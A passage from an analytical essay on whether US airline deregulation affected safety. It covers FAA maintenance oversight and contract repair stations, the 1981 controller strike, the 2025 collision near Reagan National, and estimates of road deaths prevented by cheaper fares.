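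In 2015 the FAA began to introduce a single risk-based system, the Safety Assurance System. GAO reported in 2016 that the FAA had set no goals or measures for judging whether the system worked.

It is hard to say how much danger these failings caused. An auditor's job is to find faults, so a long run of critical reports doesn't measure how serious the faults are. US airlines had less than one fatal accident per 5 million flights from 2002 through 2004, while GAO was finding many faults.

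### Who maintains the aircraft

Meanwhile, airlines moved much of the maintenance that inspectors were supposed to watch from their own hangars to repair stations, which are outside companies certified by the FAA to maintain aircraft or parts. GAO counted nearly 4,800 repair stations in the United States and abroad in 2016.

ValuJet and other low-cost airlines contracted out their heavy maintenance in the 1990s, and older airlines contracted out more of theirs after 2001 as they cut costs and closed maintenance facilities. From 2010 through 2014, contracted work stayed between 58 and 64 percent of maintenance spending at the 28 airlines that GAO examined.

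Airlines generally do light overnight maintenance themselves and contract out some or all of the heavier work, which can need special skills and equipment. Industry representatives told GAO that the choice depends on cost, the quality of available repair stations, and service contracts with the original parts manufacturers. Contracting out can be efficient because a shop that overhauls one type of engine for ten airlines can keep specialists and machines busy that a single airline could not.

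An airline can hire another company to do maintenance, but it stays legally responsible for the condition of the aircraft. It may use a company that has no repair station certificate if the company works under the airline's maintenance program and a licensed mechanic approves the work. The FAA supervises such a company mainly through the airline, so the company's work gets less oversight when the airline is careless.

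### Air Midwest Flight 5481

On January 8, 2003, a Beech 1900D turboprop went out of control just after takeoff from Charlotte, North Carolina, and crashed, killing all 21 people aboard. Two nights earlier, a mechanic had wrongly adjusted the cables to the elevator, the part of the tail that raises and lowers the nose. This left the pilots with only about half the normal movement for pushing the nose down, according to the NTSB. The aircraft was also too heavy at the back, partly because FAA guidance assumed passengers weighed less than they did, and neither problem alone would have caused the crash.

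Air Midwest, which flew the route as US Airways Express, owned the maintenance program and ran a station in Huntington, West Virginia. It paid a contractor, Raytheon Aerospace, to staff the station. Raytheon Aerospace supplied the inspectors but hired the mechanics from a third company, Structural Modification and Repair Technicians (SMART).

The SMART mechanic skipped nine steps that applied to the aircraft when he adjusted the cable tension. One of them was to move the elevator to 14 degrees nose-down, and he would have discovered that it stopped at about 7. The Raytheon Aerospace inspector knew that the mechanic was skipping steps and thought this was normal. He had also been training the mechanic in the task, and he then approved the work himself. The rules required a second person to check the work but did not explicitly forbid that person from being the trainer.

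Nobody from Air Midwest was in a good position to notice problems. Its only employee at Huntington normally worked days, and the heavy maintenance took place at night. Air Midwest's director of quality assurance, in Kansas, oversaw the inspectors through Raytheon Aerospace managers in Florida and Mississippi. The foreman that night, another SMART employee, had not finished his own training on the aircraft.

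Air Midwest's contract stated that the airline was responsible for quality control, but in practice each company could assume that another was checking. "There were errors at every level," the NTSB's chairman said, according to the Sun Journal. The FAA investigated the mechanic, the inspector and the foreman and found that none of them had broken its rules.

The FAA already knew about some of these problems, and for two years from October 2000 it had sent Air Midwest letters urging it to improve its maintenance training. More inspectors might not have prevented the crash of Flight 5481, because the FAA's existing inspectors had reported the weakness in training and the agency did not make the airline fix it.

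The NTSB listed the FAA's poor oversight of Air Midwest's maintenance as a contributing cause of the airline's crash. It also faulted the agency's supervision of maintenance in the crashes of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 and the Chalk's seaplane. The three crashes killed 129 people between 2000 and 2005. The NTSB's findings are better evidence for the third view than the accident rates are, although they don't prove that better inspection would have prevented the crashes.

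### Whether contracting out causes accidents

Flight 5481 shows how contracted maintenance can go wrong, but Alaska and Chalk's made fatal mistakes in maintenance they managed themselves. Blaming outsourcing in general would require evidence that contracted work goes wrong more often.

The main studies of deregulation and safety do not establish a link between contracted maintenance and accidents. Rose and Evans, for instance, compared airlines by their profits, size or experience, not by how much maintenance they contracted out. Contracting is unlikely to have made flying much more dangerous, because fatal accidents were much rarer in 2010–2014, when most maintenance spending went to contractors, than in the 1980s, though better aircraft could have hidden a small increase in danger.

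Comparing repair stations directly would require knowing how much work each one does. A station whose aircraft had ten defects is more careful than one whose aircraft had five if it handled three times as many aircraft. GAO found in 2016 that the FAA did not collect this data and recommended that it start, because the FAA had once said the data could help identify high-risk stations.

The FAA refused, calling volume too subjective to be a useful sign of risk. In January 2024 it said it relied on other signs, such as staff turnover, rapid growth and financial condition. A brake repair and a complete overhaul are hard to add together, but the FAA could count them separately. Without some count, it cannot know which stations do the most work for US airlines. GAO also found that some stations were receiving about 50 visits a year from the FAA offices that oversee airlines, in addition to any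 from the offices that oversee repair stations.

Foreign repair stations attract the most criticism. According to TWU Local 514's *Foreign Aircraft Maintenance Fact Sheet* (2023), the number of FAA-certificated stations abroad had grown by more than 30 percent in four years, with 78 in China and 54 in Singapore. The union represents airline mechanics and, like McGee, objected to the looser rules on drug testing and security checks abroad. GAO also found differences in the rules on personnel and drug testing, and reported that FAA inspectors had difficulty making routine and unannounced inspections abroad.

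The industry replies that nobody has shown a safety problem. In *Maintaining Simplicity in Newly Required Part 121 Reports*, the Aeronautical Repair Station Association calls the newest rules "a legislative solution in search of a problem" and blames unions that want to keep the work in the United States. It adds that the FAA, the airlines and outside auditors already check foreign stations. The charge about motives has some merit, since TWU (2025) welcomed the new drug-testing rule partly because it gave airlines another reason to use American workers. But the association's members also have a financial interest in this work, and the FAA has not collected the data that might settle the argument.

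### The 2024 law

Congress sided mostly with the unions in May 2024, when it passed a law renewing the FAA's authority. The requirements for foreign repair stations, now in the U.S. Code, are only partly in effect:

| Requirement | Status |
|---|---|
| An unannounced FAA inspection of each foreign station every year | In the law since May 2024 |
| No certificates for new stations, and no new heavy-maintenance contracts, in countries whose aviation authorities the FAA rates below international standards | In the law since May 2024 |
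| Yearly reports from airlines on heavy maintenance abroad | In the law, but in August 2026 the FAA was still completing the paperwork review for collecting them |
| Licenses or equivalent for supervisors and for staff who approve the work | Due by November 2025; the FAA had not begun a rule in May 2025 |
| Security checks on workers | No deadline for a final rule; the FAA had not begun one in May 2025 |
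| Drug and alcohol testing | Final rule in December 2024; stations must comply by December 20, 2027 |

The testing rule has taken longest. Congress first ordered the FAA in 2012 to propose one, and foreign stations won't have to comply until almost 16 years later. According to Asian Aviation's *FAA requiring drug/alcohol testing for foreign MRO workers*, the rule affects about 977 stations. Few countries require such testing (FAA, 2024), so the rule will change a good deal for these stations. A foreign government or station can ask the FAA to accept a comparable program of its own.

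The inspection requirement may change less than it seems to. ARSA and two other trade groups told the FAA in October 2024 that foreign authorities could make the unannounced visits under existing agreements. The law requires FAA inspectors to make these visits, but in a manner consistent with those agreements, so it is open to dispute whether foreign authorities can make them instead.

The airlines' reports could be the most useful part for research. *Reporting Requirements Per Title 49 of the United States Code*, an FAA notice of August 2026, describes them. Each airline must state where it had heavy maintenance done abroad, what the work was, and any resulting safety defects it found within 30 days of the aircraft's return to service. This gives the FAA some of the information on volume that GAO wanted. But the reports cover only foreign work, so they cannot by themselves show whether foreign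 stations make more mistakes than American ones. Airlines also need not report defects they find after the 30 days, and the law keeps the reports confidential.

### SkyWest and United

Recent audits suggest that the FAA still struggles to find problems and get airlines to fix them. Earlier audits by the DOT inspector general found weak oversight behind safety problems that Allegiant, American and Southwest left unresolved for a long time, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Long-Unresolved Issues’*.

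The FAA's oversight of SkyWest, the largest US regional airline, fell short mostly in follow-up. The DOT Office of Inspector General reported in July 2025 that the FAA had failed for more than four years to resolve problems with how SkyWest remotely cleared aircraft to fly after maintenance. Managers in the responsible FAA office told inspectors to use a compliance method that was not in FAA guidance, and inspectors did not always recognize repeat violations. Still, the FAA had dealt with 26 of the 32 issues it had been working on since 2021, according to AVweb's *DOT Watchdog Faults FAA Oversight Of SkyWest Maintenance Practices*.

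The FAA had too few people overseeing United. An audit dated February 18, 2026, found that a third of the positions in the responsible FAA office were vacant. Two inspectors covered an operation that handles more than 2,000 engines, and one was due to retire within the year, according to an Aviation Week article reprinted in JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *DOT IG points out that 2 FAA MX inspectors not keeping up*.

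When the office lacked staff or travel money, inspectors sometimes did inspections remotely. FAA policy was to postpone an inspection that nobody could do on site, but Newsday reports that inspectors told the auditors their managers had instructed them to go ahead remotely. The inspectors marked whatever they could not see as "not observable", a label meant for cases such as checking a de-icing procedure in summer.

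In *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, Behm (2026) told a House subcommittee that the FAA's risk models make no allowance for the uncertainty of virtual inspections. This matters more under a risk-based system than it would have under the old list, because inspection results now help decide where inspectors go next. If inspectors miss a fault because they could not see it on a screen, the system may send later inspections elsewhere.

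The audit is evidence about the FAA's oversight more than about United's aircraft. After a series of incidents at United in 2024, the FAA carried out one of its periodic in-depth reviews and said it found no significant safety issues. The FAA accepted five of the audit's six recommendations and planned to act on them by the end of 2026.

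## Whether crowded hubs and too few controllers added danger

The FAA inspects airlines and also runs air traffic control. An airline that adds flights depends on controllers it does not employ and, usually, on runways that a public authority owns. Savage reports that scheduled departures rose by 44 percent between 1978 and 1987, but no major airport opened between Dallas-Fort Worth in 1973 and Denver in 1995. Critics of deregulation feared that the crowding would lead to collisions.

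### How hubs changed the traffic

In a hub-and-spoke network, an airline brings passengers from many cities to one airport, the hub, where they change planes. Twenty routes from a hub can link 20 cities with the hub and with one another. Linking all 21 cities to one another with nonstop flights would take 210 routes. The CAB's control of routes had made hubs hard to build, but most large airlines built them once they could choose their own routes.

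Passengers dislike long waits between flights, so a hub airline schedules a wave of arrivals followed by a wave of departures. This makes controllers' work harder even if the number of flights stays the same. Suppose 60 aircraft use an airport in an hour. If they are spread evenly, with 15 in each quarter-hour, 420 pairs share a quarter-hour and might get in each other's way, compared with 870 pairs if the aircraft come in two waves of 30, each within a single quarter-hour.

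Changing planes also exposes a passenger to another takeoff and landing. Rose cites Severin Borenstein's figures, in which passengers changed planes on 27.3 percent of trips in 1978 and 32.8 percent in 1990. If everyone else flew nonstop, the average trip went from 1.273 flights to 1.328. Barnett and Higgins found a death risk of 1 in 7.4 million per flight for 1979–86, so the extra 0.055 of a flight adds about a 1 in 135 million chance of death to the average trip. Rose could not tell how often "direct" flights had stopped on the way, but did not expect this to change the conclusion. The extra takeoffs and landings add too little risk to matter much, so the argument that hubs made flying more dangerous depends on crowding.

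### The 1981 strike

Three years into deregulation, the FAA lost most of its controllers. About 11,400 of the 17,272 controllers went on strike on August 3, 1981, according to the NTSB's *Air Traffic Control System*. Federal employees may not legally strike, and President Ronald Reagan fired about 11,000 of the strikers. The remaining controllers, with help from supervisors and the military, kept the system running by handling fewer aircraft. Capacity fell to between 75 and 83 percent of what airlines had scheduled before the strike.

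Rebuilding the controller workforce took most of the decade. In March 1986, GAO found that the FAA still had fewer controllers than before the strike and that only 66 percent of them were fully qualified, below the goal of 75 percent. GAO's *S. 2417 and the Status of FAA's Controller and Inspector Work Forces* (1986) reported that about 60 percent of trainees dropped out, almost double the rate the FAA had assumed. By July 1987, the agency had reached the 15,000 controllers that Congress required, but according to GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing and Related Issues* (1987), they were handling considerably more traffic than the larger workforce had before the strike.

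In a follow-up study published in 1983, the NTSB raised concerns about controllers' workload, stress and fatigue, and about how the FAA reported and investigated their errors. GAO was more critical. Its consultant, the Flight Safety Foundation, had studied the controllers for the FAA in 1981 and now compared conditions with its earlier findings. GAO told Congress that the foundation had concluded the system no longer provided the same level of safety as before the strike. GAO wanted the FAA to match traffic to what its controllers could handle. According to GAO, the FAA replied that it already did this, and that controllers might feel overworked without being overloaded.

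GAO's evidence was mostly about working conditions. Its 1988 survey drew 5,098 replies to 6,469 questionnaires, and GAO reports that opinions had hardly changed since 1985. In GAO's *Serious Problems Continue to Trouble the Air Traffic Control Work Force* (1989), controllers complained of too much traffic, overtime, old equipment and the way airlines scheduled their flights. Managers of the same facilities were much more content. Both groups had an interest in their answers, but the FAA's own figures on staffing and overtime supported the controllers' claim that there were too few of them for the work. That shortage does not by itself establish that passengers were in danger.

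### Separating the strike from deregulation

The controllers' strike was a dispute between the government and its employees, and the loss of controllers would have strained the system regardless of who set airline fares. Deregulation added flights, and a rough calculation can separate its effect from that of the strike.

Scheduled departures rose by 44 percent between 1978 and 1987, but traffic would have grown anyway. Savage cites an estimate, from work with Bylow, that deregulation itself raised departures by 6.7 percent. The 15,000 controllers of 1987 were about 13 percent fewer than the 17,272 before the strike. Together these figures give:

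| Change between 1978 and 1987 | Effect on departures per controller |
|---|---|
| Flights added by deregulation | +7% |
| Other growth in flights | +35% |
| Fewer controllers | +15% |
| All three combined | +66% |

The estimate probably understates the effect of the strike, because many of the new controllers were not fully qualified. It also understates deregulation's effect at hubs, where the extra flights arrived in waves. But even if deregulation had caused half the growth in traffic, it would have raised the workload by about 20 percent, not much more than the loss of controllers did. Most of the strain of the 1980s had other causes, which critics who blamed deregulation alone overlooked.

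The FAA could have kept most of the "other growth" from adding to controllers' workload by hiring more controllers as traffic rose. But after the strike, it spent six years rebuilding a workforce that was still smaller than the one it could have expanded before.

### Near collisions and actual accidents

Critics such as Dempsey cited the FAA's count of near midair collisions as evidence of crowding. The count more than tripled between 1982 and 1987. The FAA counts an event if two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other or if a pilot reports a danger of collision.

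The strike explains why near collisions were so low in 1982, Dempsey's starting year. If aircraft fly at random, the number of possible conflicts grows with the square of the traffic. Cutting traffic to between 75 and 83 percent of its earlier level should reduce near collisions by 31 to 44 percent, and they fell by 45 percent between 1980 and 1982. By the same rule, 44 percent more departures would turn the 504 near collisions of 1978 into about 1,045, close to the 1,058 in 1987.

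Crowding could therefore account for the whole rise. However, it can't account for the fall of more than half over the next three years, when traffic did not shrink nearly that much, so the close match may be a coincidence. Pilots' willingness to report may also have changed in either period, and, as Savage points out, the count doesn't show who was at fault. *Impact of Air Traffic Controllers' Strike on the Safety of National Airspace*, a study for the FAA, focused instead on operational errors, in which controllers let aircraft get too close, because these reflect controllers' performance more directly.

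The accident record gives the critics less support. By Oster and Zorn's figures, air traffic control was the primary cause of 4.9 percent of established carriers' accidents in 1970–78 and 4.5 percent in 1979–85, even though the later period includes the strike and its aftermath. The later share works out to about three accidents in seven years. At the 1970s rate, the same number of flights would have had about seven, or about four after allowing for the long-run decline in accidents. Three accidents are too few to rule out a 50 percent increase in the danger from controllers' errors, but they make a doubling unlikely.

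This is probably due in large part to how the FAA responded to the strike. It reduced the number of flights when it had too few controllers, so the shortage mostly caused delays. Crowding becomes dangerous when someone tries to avoid those delays by reducing safety margins.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport (DCA) collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft.

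When the NTSB's chairwoman explained the collision's causes to Congress a year later, she described an airport that regularly had too little space between arrivals (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). The regional radar facility had agreed to leave four miles between them so that other aircraft could take off in the gaps, but it left less about 40 percent of the time. Tower controllers made up the space by asking some pilots to land on a different runway. On the evening of the collision, the controller asked the jet's crew to switch from runway 1 to runway 33, which only 5 to 7 percent of northbound arrivals had used in the previous year. The approach to runway 33 crossed a helicopter route along the river.

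Helicopters on that part of the route were supposed to stay below 200 feet. The Black Hawk's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Over about a year, 49 percent of 523 helicopter flights on that stretch exceeded the limit at some point. AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reports that even a helicopter at the maximum altitude could have been no more than 75 feet below a jet landing on runway 33.

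The controller left it to the helicopter crew to keep clear of the jet. This practice, called visual separation, makes a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft responsible for avoiding it. The instructor pilot in the helicopter twice said he had the jet in sight, but he was probably looking at a different aircraft in a line of lights approaching runway 1. Without visual separation, the rules would have required the aircraft to stay a mile and a half apart, or 500 feet apart vertically. Controllers at DCA preferred visual separation because keeping the standard distances would have meant holding helicopters and sending airliners around for another approach.

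About 90 seconds before the collision, one controller was handling 12 aircraft, including both airplanes and helicopters. He had felt "a little overwhelmed" some minutes earlier, when he was handling ten. The NTSB found that the controller shortage was not the reason for this workload. Although the tower was below its staffing target, it had enough people that evening to put a separate controller on helicopters, and the NTSB concluded that the supervisor should have done so. The supervisor had been in that role for more than two hours without a break and was probably less alert as a result.

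The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its statement of probable cause with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, and the agency's failure to act on warnings. FLYING's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* reports more than 15,000 close encounters between airliners and helicopters at DCA before the collision, from October 2021 to December 2024. The NTSB has now asked the FAA to define such encounters objectively and publish a database of them, which would also have been useful in the 1980s.

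The NTSB listed an "unsustainable" arrival rate and airline scheduling among the contributing factors. In 2023 the radar facility had asked for a lower arrival rate. Its manager told investigators that the request was not escalated because it was "too political". Software for spacing out arrivals had been in place for at least ten years, but the FAA had never switched it on there. In February 2025 the project was on hold for lack of money.

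### Who sets the number of flights at DCA

Airlines cannot freely add flights at Reagan National Airport (DCA). The airport's *DCA Slot (High Density) Rule* explains that a 1969 federal rule limits DCA to 60 takeoffs and landings an hour, 48 of them for airlines, and that changing the number takes an act of Congress. Congress has added 64 daily slots since 2000, according to Vasile (2026), in *New Bill Would Scale Back Traffic at DCA*. Deregulation therefore had little to do with how many aircraft the airport handled.

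The timing of arrivals may have contributed to the danger. Airlines at Reagan National Airport (DCA) often grouped their flights into the last half of one hour and the first half of the next. In principle, they could schedule 96 flights in those 60 minutes without exceeding either hour's limit. LaGuardia Airport in New York sets limits for each half-hour, and the NTSB wants the FAA to do the same at DCA. But the CAB had no power over flight frequency, so airlines could also have grouped their flights this way under regulation.

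Within about a week of the collision, the FAA cut arrivals at Reagan National (DCA) from 28 an hour to 26 (AirlineGeeks, *FAA Drops Flight Arrival Rate at Reagan National*, 2025). In September 2026, Virginia's two senators introduced a bill that would cap arrivals at 28 in any 60 minutes, which would stop airlines from bunching flights around the turn of the hour. The bill would also remove six slots a year from 2028 to 2032. In November, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended that Congress add no flights at DCA until the FAA publishes a study of the airport's safety and capacity (Ryan, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*, 2026).

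A cap would give controllers more room, but it would not fix every problem the Academies' committee found. The FAA permanently restricted helicopters near the airport in January 2026. But AIN reports that on four days that November, the tower's controllers assigned no altitudes to the helicopters they handled, although pilots should expect one according to the route chart.

### Public shortages and private schedules

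The controller shortage extends well beyond Washington. The FAA hired a record 2,235 trainees in the 2026 fiscal year (Ryan, *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring*, 2026). But because it lacks controllers, it has excused airlines from using all their slots at DCA and two New York airports until October 2027 (PolicyRisk, *FAA Grants Airports Staffing Relief Through 2027*, 2026). In 2025 the facility that handles arrivals at Newark had 48 percent of the staff it needed, and the FAA limited flights there (Travel Weekly, *FAA proposes Newark flight cap extension through October 2026*).

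Equipment has been a problem for even longer. The FAA began a plan to modernize air traffic control in 1981 and canceled it in 1994, when it was years late and well over budget. According to *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (Chappell, 2026), a contractor trying to fix a network problem in November 2026 accidentally caused a nationwide halt to departures.

The government bears most of the responsibility for this. Savage reports that many people blamed Congress for interfering with how the FAA spent the aviation trust fund, and blamed federal purchasing rules for delaying new equipment. In Moses and Savage's formula, the government did not adjust C, the infrastructure, when deregulation changed E, the airlines' incentives.

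Airlines still have some responsibility, because each one chooses its schedule without paying for the crowding it causes. Savage noted in the 1990s that American airports charged landing fees by weight, so landing the same plane cost no more at the busiest hour than at a quiet one. A recent example of crowding is Chicago's O'Hare Airport, a hub for both United and American. The two airlines expanded their schedules for summer 2026 until the airport had more than 3,080 flights on peak days, according to Airways, although the FAA thought it could manage only about 2,800. More controllers would not have created more runway space. The FAA proposed a daily cap on flights, which both airlines supported. The cap left them free to set their own fares and choose where to fly.

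## How many road deaths cheaper fares prevented

In the late 1980s, car travel in the United States killed 12.8 people per billion passenger-miles and airline travel killed 0.27, according to Savage. Measuring risk per mile makes flying look safer, but not by nearly enough to explain a gap this wide. On Savage's figures, taking a flight was about as risky as driving 21 miles. If deregulation made flying cheaper, and cheaper flights led people to fly instead of drive, it could have saved lives overall even if it made flying slightly more dangerous. It is hard to estimate how many people switched.

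### The estimate of 1,700 lives a year

The largest estimate, about 1,700 fewer road deaths a year, comes from *The Impact of Airline Deregulation on Highway Safety* (McKenzie and Warner, 1987). McKenzie and Warner modeled how far Americans drove each year from 1966 to 1985, using population, income, average highway speed, the cost of driving and whether airlines had been deregulated. Americans drove 3.9 percent less in the deregulated years than the other variables predicted, and McKenzie and Warner estimated the reduction in deaths from that difference.

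The switch is the weak point because it picks up anything that held driving down after 1978 and is missing from the model, such as the gasoline shortages of 1979. The model also doesn't include air fares. McKenzie and Warner made their results conditional on all of the missing mileage being directly or indirectly due to deregulation.

Rose tested the estimate against the growth of air travel. A 3.9 percent reduction came to 43 billion car miles a year. With two people in the average car on an intercity trip, that makes

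43 billion × 2.0 = 86 billion passenger-miles a year

If those people flew instead, they added 86 billion passenger-miles to airline traffic. But that traffic grew by only about 70 billion passenger-miles between 1975 and 1980, and by 140 billion between 1975 and 1985. Former drivers would have to account for most of the growth, even though air travel had already been growing for decades. Rose called the implied shift from driving to flying implausibly large. McKenzie himself later estimated that deregulation added 671 billion passenger-miles of air travel over 11 years, or 61 billion a year, which is less than the 86 billion that supposedly came from cars alone.

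Rose did not dismiss the idea, though. Even a shift one-fifth as large would have saved over 300 lives a year, more than the number of passengers who died on US airlines in any of the previous ten years.

McKenzie also made a deliberately low estimate of 27 fewer road deaths a year. For the 671 billion passenger-miles, he used an FAA research group's assumption that 5 percent of the extra air travel from lower fares would come from families who would otherwise have driven. His other estimate is about 60 times higher.

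### Bylow and Savage's model

In *The Effect of Airline Deregulation on Automobile Fatalities*, Bylow and Savage (1991) included air fares in the model. They used annual figures for 1965 to 1988 and counted only driving on Interstates and major rural roads, where a flight might replace a car trip.

The first step was to estimate how driving responds to air travel. When fares fell by 10 percent relative to the price of gasoline, people drove about 1.8 percent less on these roads. When airlines ran 10 percent more flights, people drove about 0.9 percent less, though this effect was not statistically significant.

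Next they estimated what deregulation had done to fares and flights, allowing for wages, fuel prices, trip length, aircraft size and the long-run trend. Fares came out 8.6 percent lower and departures 6.7 percent higher. Putting the two steps together gives

driving with deregulation ÷ driving without it = 0.914^0.176 × 1.067^(−0.092) ≈ 0.978

or 2.2 percent less driving. Over 11 years this came to 104 billion car miles. At two people per car, that is about 19 billion passenger-miles a year, which passes Rose's test easily.

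The last step is to convert miles not driven into deaths prevented. In 1988, for example, Americans drove 10.96 billion fewer miles, and the national rate was 2.46 deaths per 100 million miles, so the reduction prevented 270 deaths. Rural roads were over 50 percent more dangerous than average, and at the rural rate the reduction prevented 429 deaths. But airline passengers are mostly aged 30 to 50, and drivers of their age and sex have a death rate 24.1 percent below average. With that adjustment, the reduction in driving prevented an average of 205 deaths a year from 1978 to 1988 at the national rate, or 307 at the rural rate.

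This is a much better estimate than McKenzie and Warner's, but it rests on 24 data points. The fare effect is statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and the usual margin of error runs from no reduction to about 17 percent. Before the adjustment for safer drivers, the estimate also includes 294 deaths prevented by deregulation in 1978, although Carter signed the Act with only ten weeks left in the year.

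A bigger concern is that Bylow and Savage measure fares relative to gasoline prices. People drive less when gasoline is expensive, whether or not they fly instead, and gasoline prices rose and fell sharply in these years. The response they attribute to air fares may therefore be partly a response to gasoline prices. A later calculation by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, replaced 0.176 with 0.06, a figure from a 2012 study for the Federal Highway Administration that makes driving about a third as sensitive to fares.

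### Savage's balance of lives

Savage set the road deaths against his estimates for the air:

| | Change in deaths per year |
|---|---|
| New jet airlines | +1.3 |
| Airlines in financial distress | +2.5 |
| Commuter aircraft in place of jets | +5.2 to +8 |
| Less driving | −205 to −307 |
| Net effect | −193 to −298 |

He concluded that the debate over deregulation and safety should be mainly about the shift from driving to flying, not about weak airlines, new airlines or turboprops.

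The estimate of air deaths caused by deregulation could be too low. Savage did not estimate the effects of crowded airports or missed inspections, and using death rates instead of accident rates raises the total for the first three rows to as much as 29 a year. This hardly matters if Bylow and Savage are right about the roads. Even if deregulation had caused every passenger death on US airlines in an average year, about 110, the lower estimate of road deaths prevented would still be higher.

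So the balance depends on the road figure, and people disagree about how much deregulation cut fares. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Airline Deregulation* cites a 2000 estimate by Morrison and Winston that fares were 22 percent lower than they would have been under regulation. McGee thinks deregulation deserves little or no credit for lower fares, because they fell further and faster from 1960 to 1979 than in the next 19 years, and he attributes the later fall to better technology. His comparison shows that jets made flying much cheaper before 1978, but not what fares would have been afterward under the CAB, which Bylow and Savage tried to estimate.

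The next table recalculates their result with different assumptions.

| Assumption | Reduction in driving | Road deaths prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bylow and Savage's own | 2.2% | 205–307 |
| Fares 22% lower | 4.8% | 460–690 |
| Extra flights had no effect on driving | 1.6% | 150–225 |
| Deregulation did not lower fares, but extra flights still mattered | 0.6% | 55–85 |
| Cato's weaker response to fares, and no effect from extra flights | 0.5% | 50–75 |

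Every row's estimate of road deaths prevented is well above the 9 to 12 extra deaths in the air, and also above 29. If deregulation changed neither fares nor the number of flights, this benefit would disappear, but so would much of the reason to think that competition had put financial pressure on the airlines.

### How little switching it would take

To offset 12 deaths a year in the air, deregulation would have had to reduce intercity driving by only about 0.13 percent. By the FAA group's figures, that would happen if a little over 2 percent of the added air travel replaced driving. Offsetting 29 deaths would require a little over 5 percent, about the share the group assumed. The highest estimate of added air deaths is therefore roughly equal to the lowest estimate of road deaths prevented.

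None of these estimates include extra deaths on the way to the airport among people who would not otherwise have traveled. Bylow and Savage point out that their model cannot count them. If the 61 billion added passenger-miles consisted of 900-mile trips with 15 miles by car at each end, they would add 2 billion passenger-miles on the road, or about 18 deaths a year at the rate McKenzie used. Subtracting those deaths would lower the estimate of 205 only to 187, but it would lower the estimate of 27 to 9, which is effectively break-even.

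Whether deregulation saved lives overall therefore depends on whether the 5 percent assumption is realistic, and the FAA later stopped using any figure close to it. The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) argued against requiring parents to buy seats for children under two. The rule would raise the average family's cost of flying by 45 percent, and the FAA assumed that 14 percent of the families would drive instead. If each 1 percent increase in fares reduces the number of travelers by about 1.4 percent, as the earlier group had assumed, then between a quarter and a third of the lost trips would move to the road, rather than 5 percent.

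The higher share is easier to believe. The FAA reports that people used private vehicles for 95 percent of trips under 500 miles, 62 percent of trips of 500 to 749 miles, and 42 percent of trips of 750 to 999 miles. Many people who find a flight too expensive at those distances could drive instead. But the FAA conceded that nobody had firmly established how strongly air fares affect driving, and its diversion rates were assumptions.

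### Evidence that travelers switch

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and road deaths rose. Estimates of the extra deaths in the last three months of that year range from about 350 to about 1,000. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* argues that national totals cannot establish the link, because the people who gave up flying may not be the people who died on the road. In *9/11, Act II*, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer compared regions and found that deaths rose more where driving rose more. This makes a coincidence less likely, but it doesn't show whether the people who died had given up flying.

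These studies are good evidence that people will drive when they don't want to fly, but a poor basis for estimating how many will drive to save $40, because fear and new security checks kept people off planes regardless of the fare.

The NTSB disagreed with the FAA about child seats, and a commentator on CBS News said the NTSB's own research had found no correlation between higher fares and highway deaths. That finding probably does little to undermine the FAA's prediction of 72 extra deaths over ten years, because an effect of about 7 deaths a year would be hard to detect in national figures. *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, puts the number of road deaths in 2025 at 36,640.

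It is also hard to tell how the fare increases of 2026 affected road deaths. Inland News Today's *Fewer people are flying as airfare soars* (2026) reports that fares in September were more than 22 percent higher than a year earlier, and that airports had screened about 9.3 million fewer people since April. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports that driving rose by 0.8 percent in the first half of the year and road deaths fell by 2.5 percent. If all 9.3 million people had driven 600 miles instead, two to a car, they would have added less than 0.2 percent to half a year's driving. Other things changed besides air fares, including the price of jet fuel, which had more than doubled. A survey asking people who canceled flights what they did instead would be more informative than these totals.

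### Whether this answers a question about the air

Congress promised in 1978 that deregulation would not diminish the safety of air travel, and a drop in road deaths does not count toward that promise. Airlines are still responsible for skipped repairs, even if their passengers would otherwise have driven. People who switched from driving to flying became much safer, but those who already flew before 1978 got cheaper tickets and bore any added risk.

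Road deaths do matter, though, to a legislator choosing a policy. Restoring fare control to prevent 9 to 12 deaths a year in the air would probably have caused more deaths than it prevented if it had also restored the old fares. The road death rate fell from 2.46 per 100 million miles in 1988 to 1.10 in 2025, so driving that would have caused 270 deaths at the earlier rate would cause about 120 now. The risk of flying has fallen even faster, so each traveler who switches from driving to flying is still safer.

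The same reasoning is weaker against better inspection, because inspection costs little compared with what passengers pay in fares. Cato considered a proposal for the FAA to take over the aircraft certification work that Boeing employees do, at a cost of $1.8 billion a year. If passengers paid, fares would rise by 1.9 percent, which Cato estimated would cause 46 more road deaths a year. Under the FAA group's assumptions, the figure would be about 7. Fares would not have to rise if Congress paid for the inspectors out of general taxes.

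## The safety of low-cost airlines outside the United States

Many other governments opened their airline markets in the decades after 1978, and low-cost carriers grew. ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, reports in *Low cost carriers (LCCs)* that these airlines carried 984 million passengers in 2015, or 28 percent of the world's scheduled traffic. The worldwide risk of death per boarding kept falling as they grew, so low fares did not stop flying from getting safer. This trend does not show whether low-cost carriers are as safe as traditional airlines in the same country, though in Europe they seem to be. Indonesia had a very bad safety record for a period after its market opened, but the crashes involved traditional airlines as well as low-cost ones.

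### Comparing the two kinds of airline

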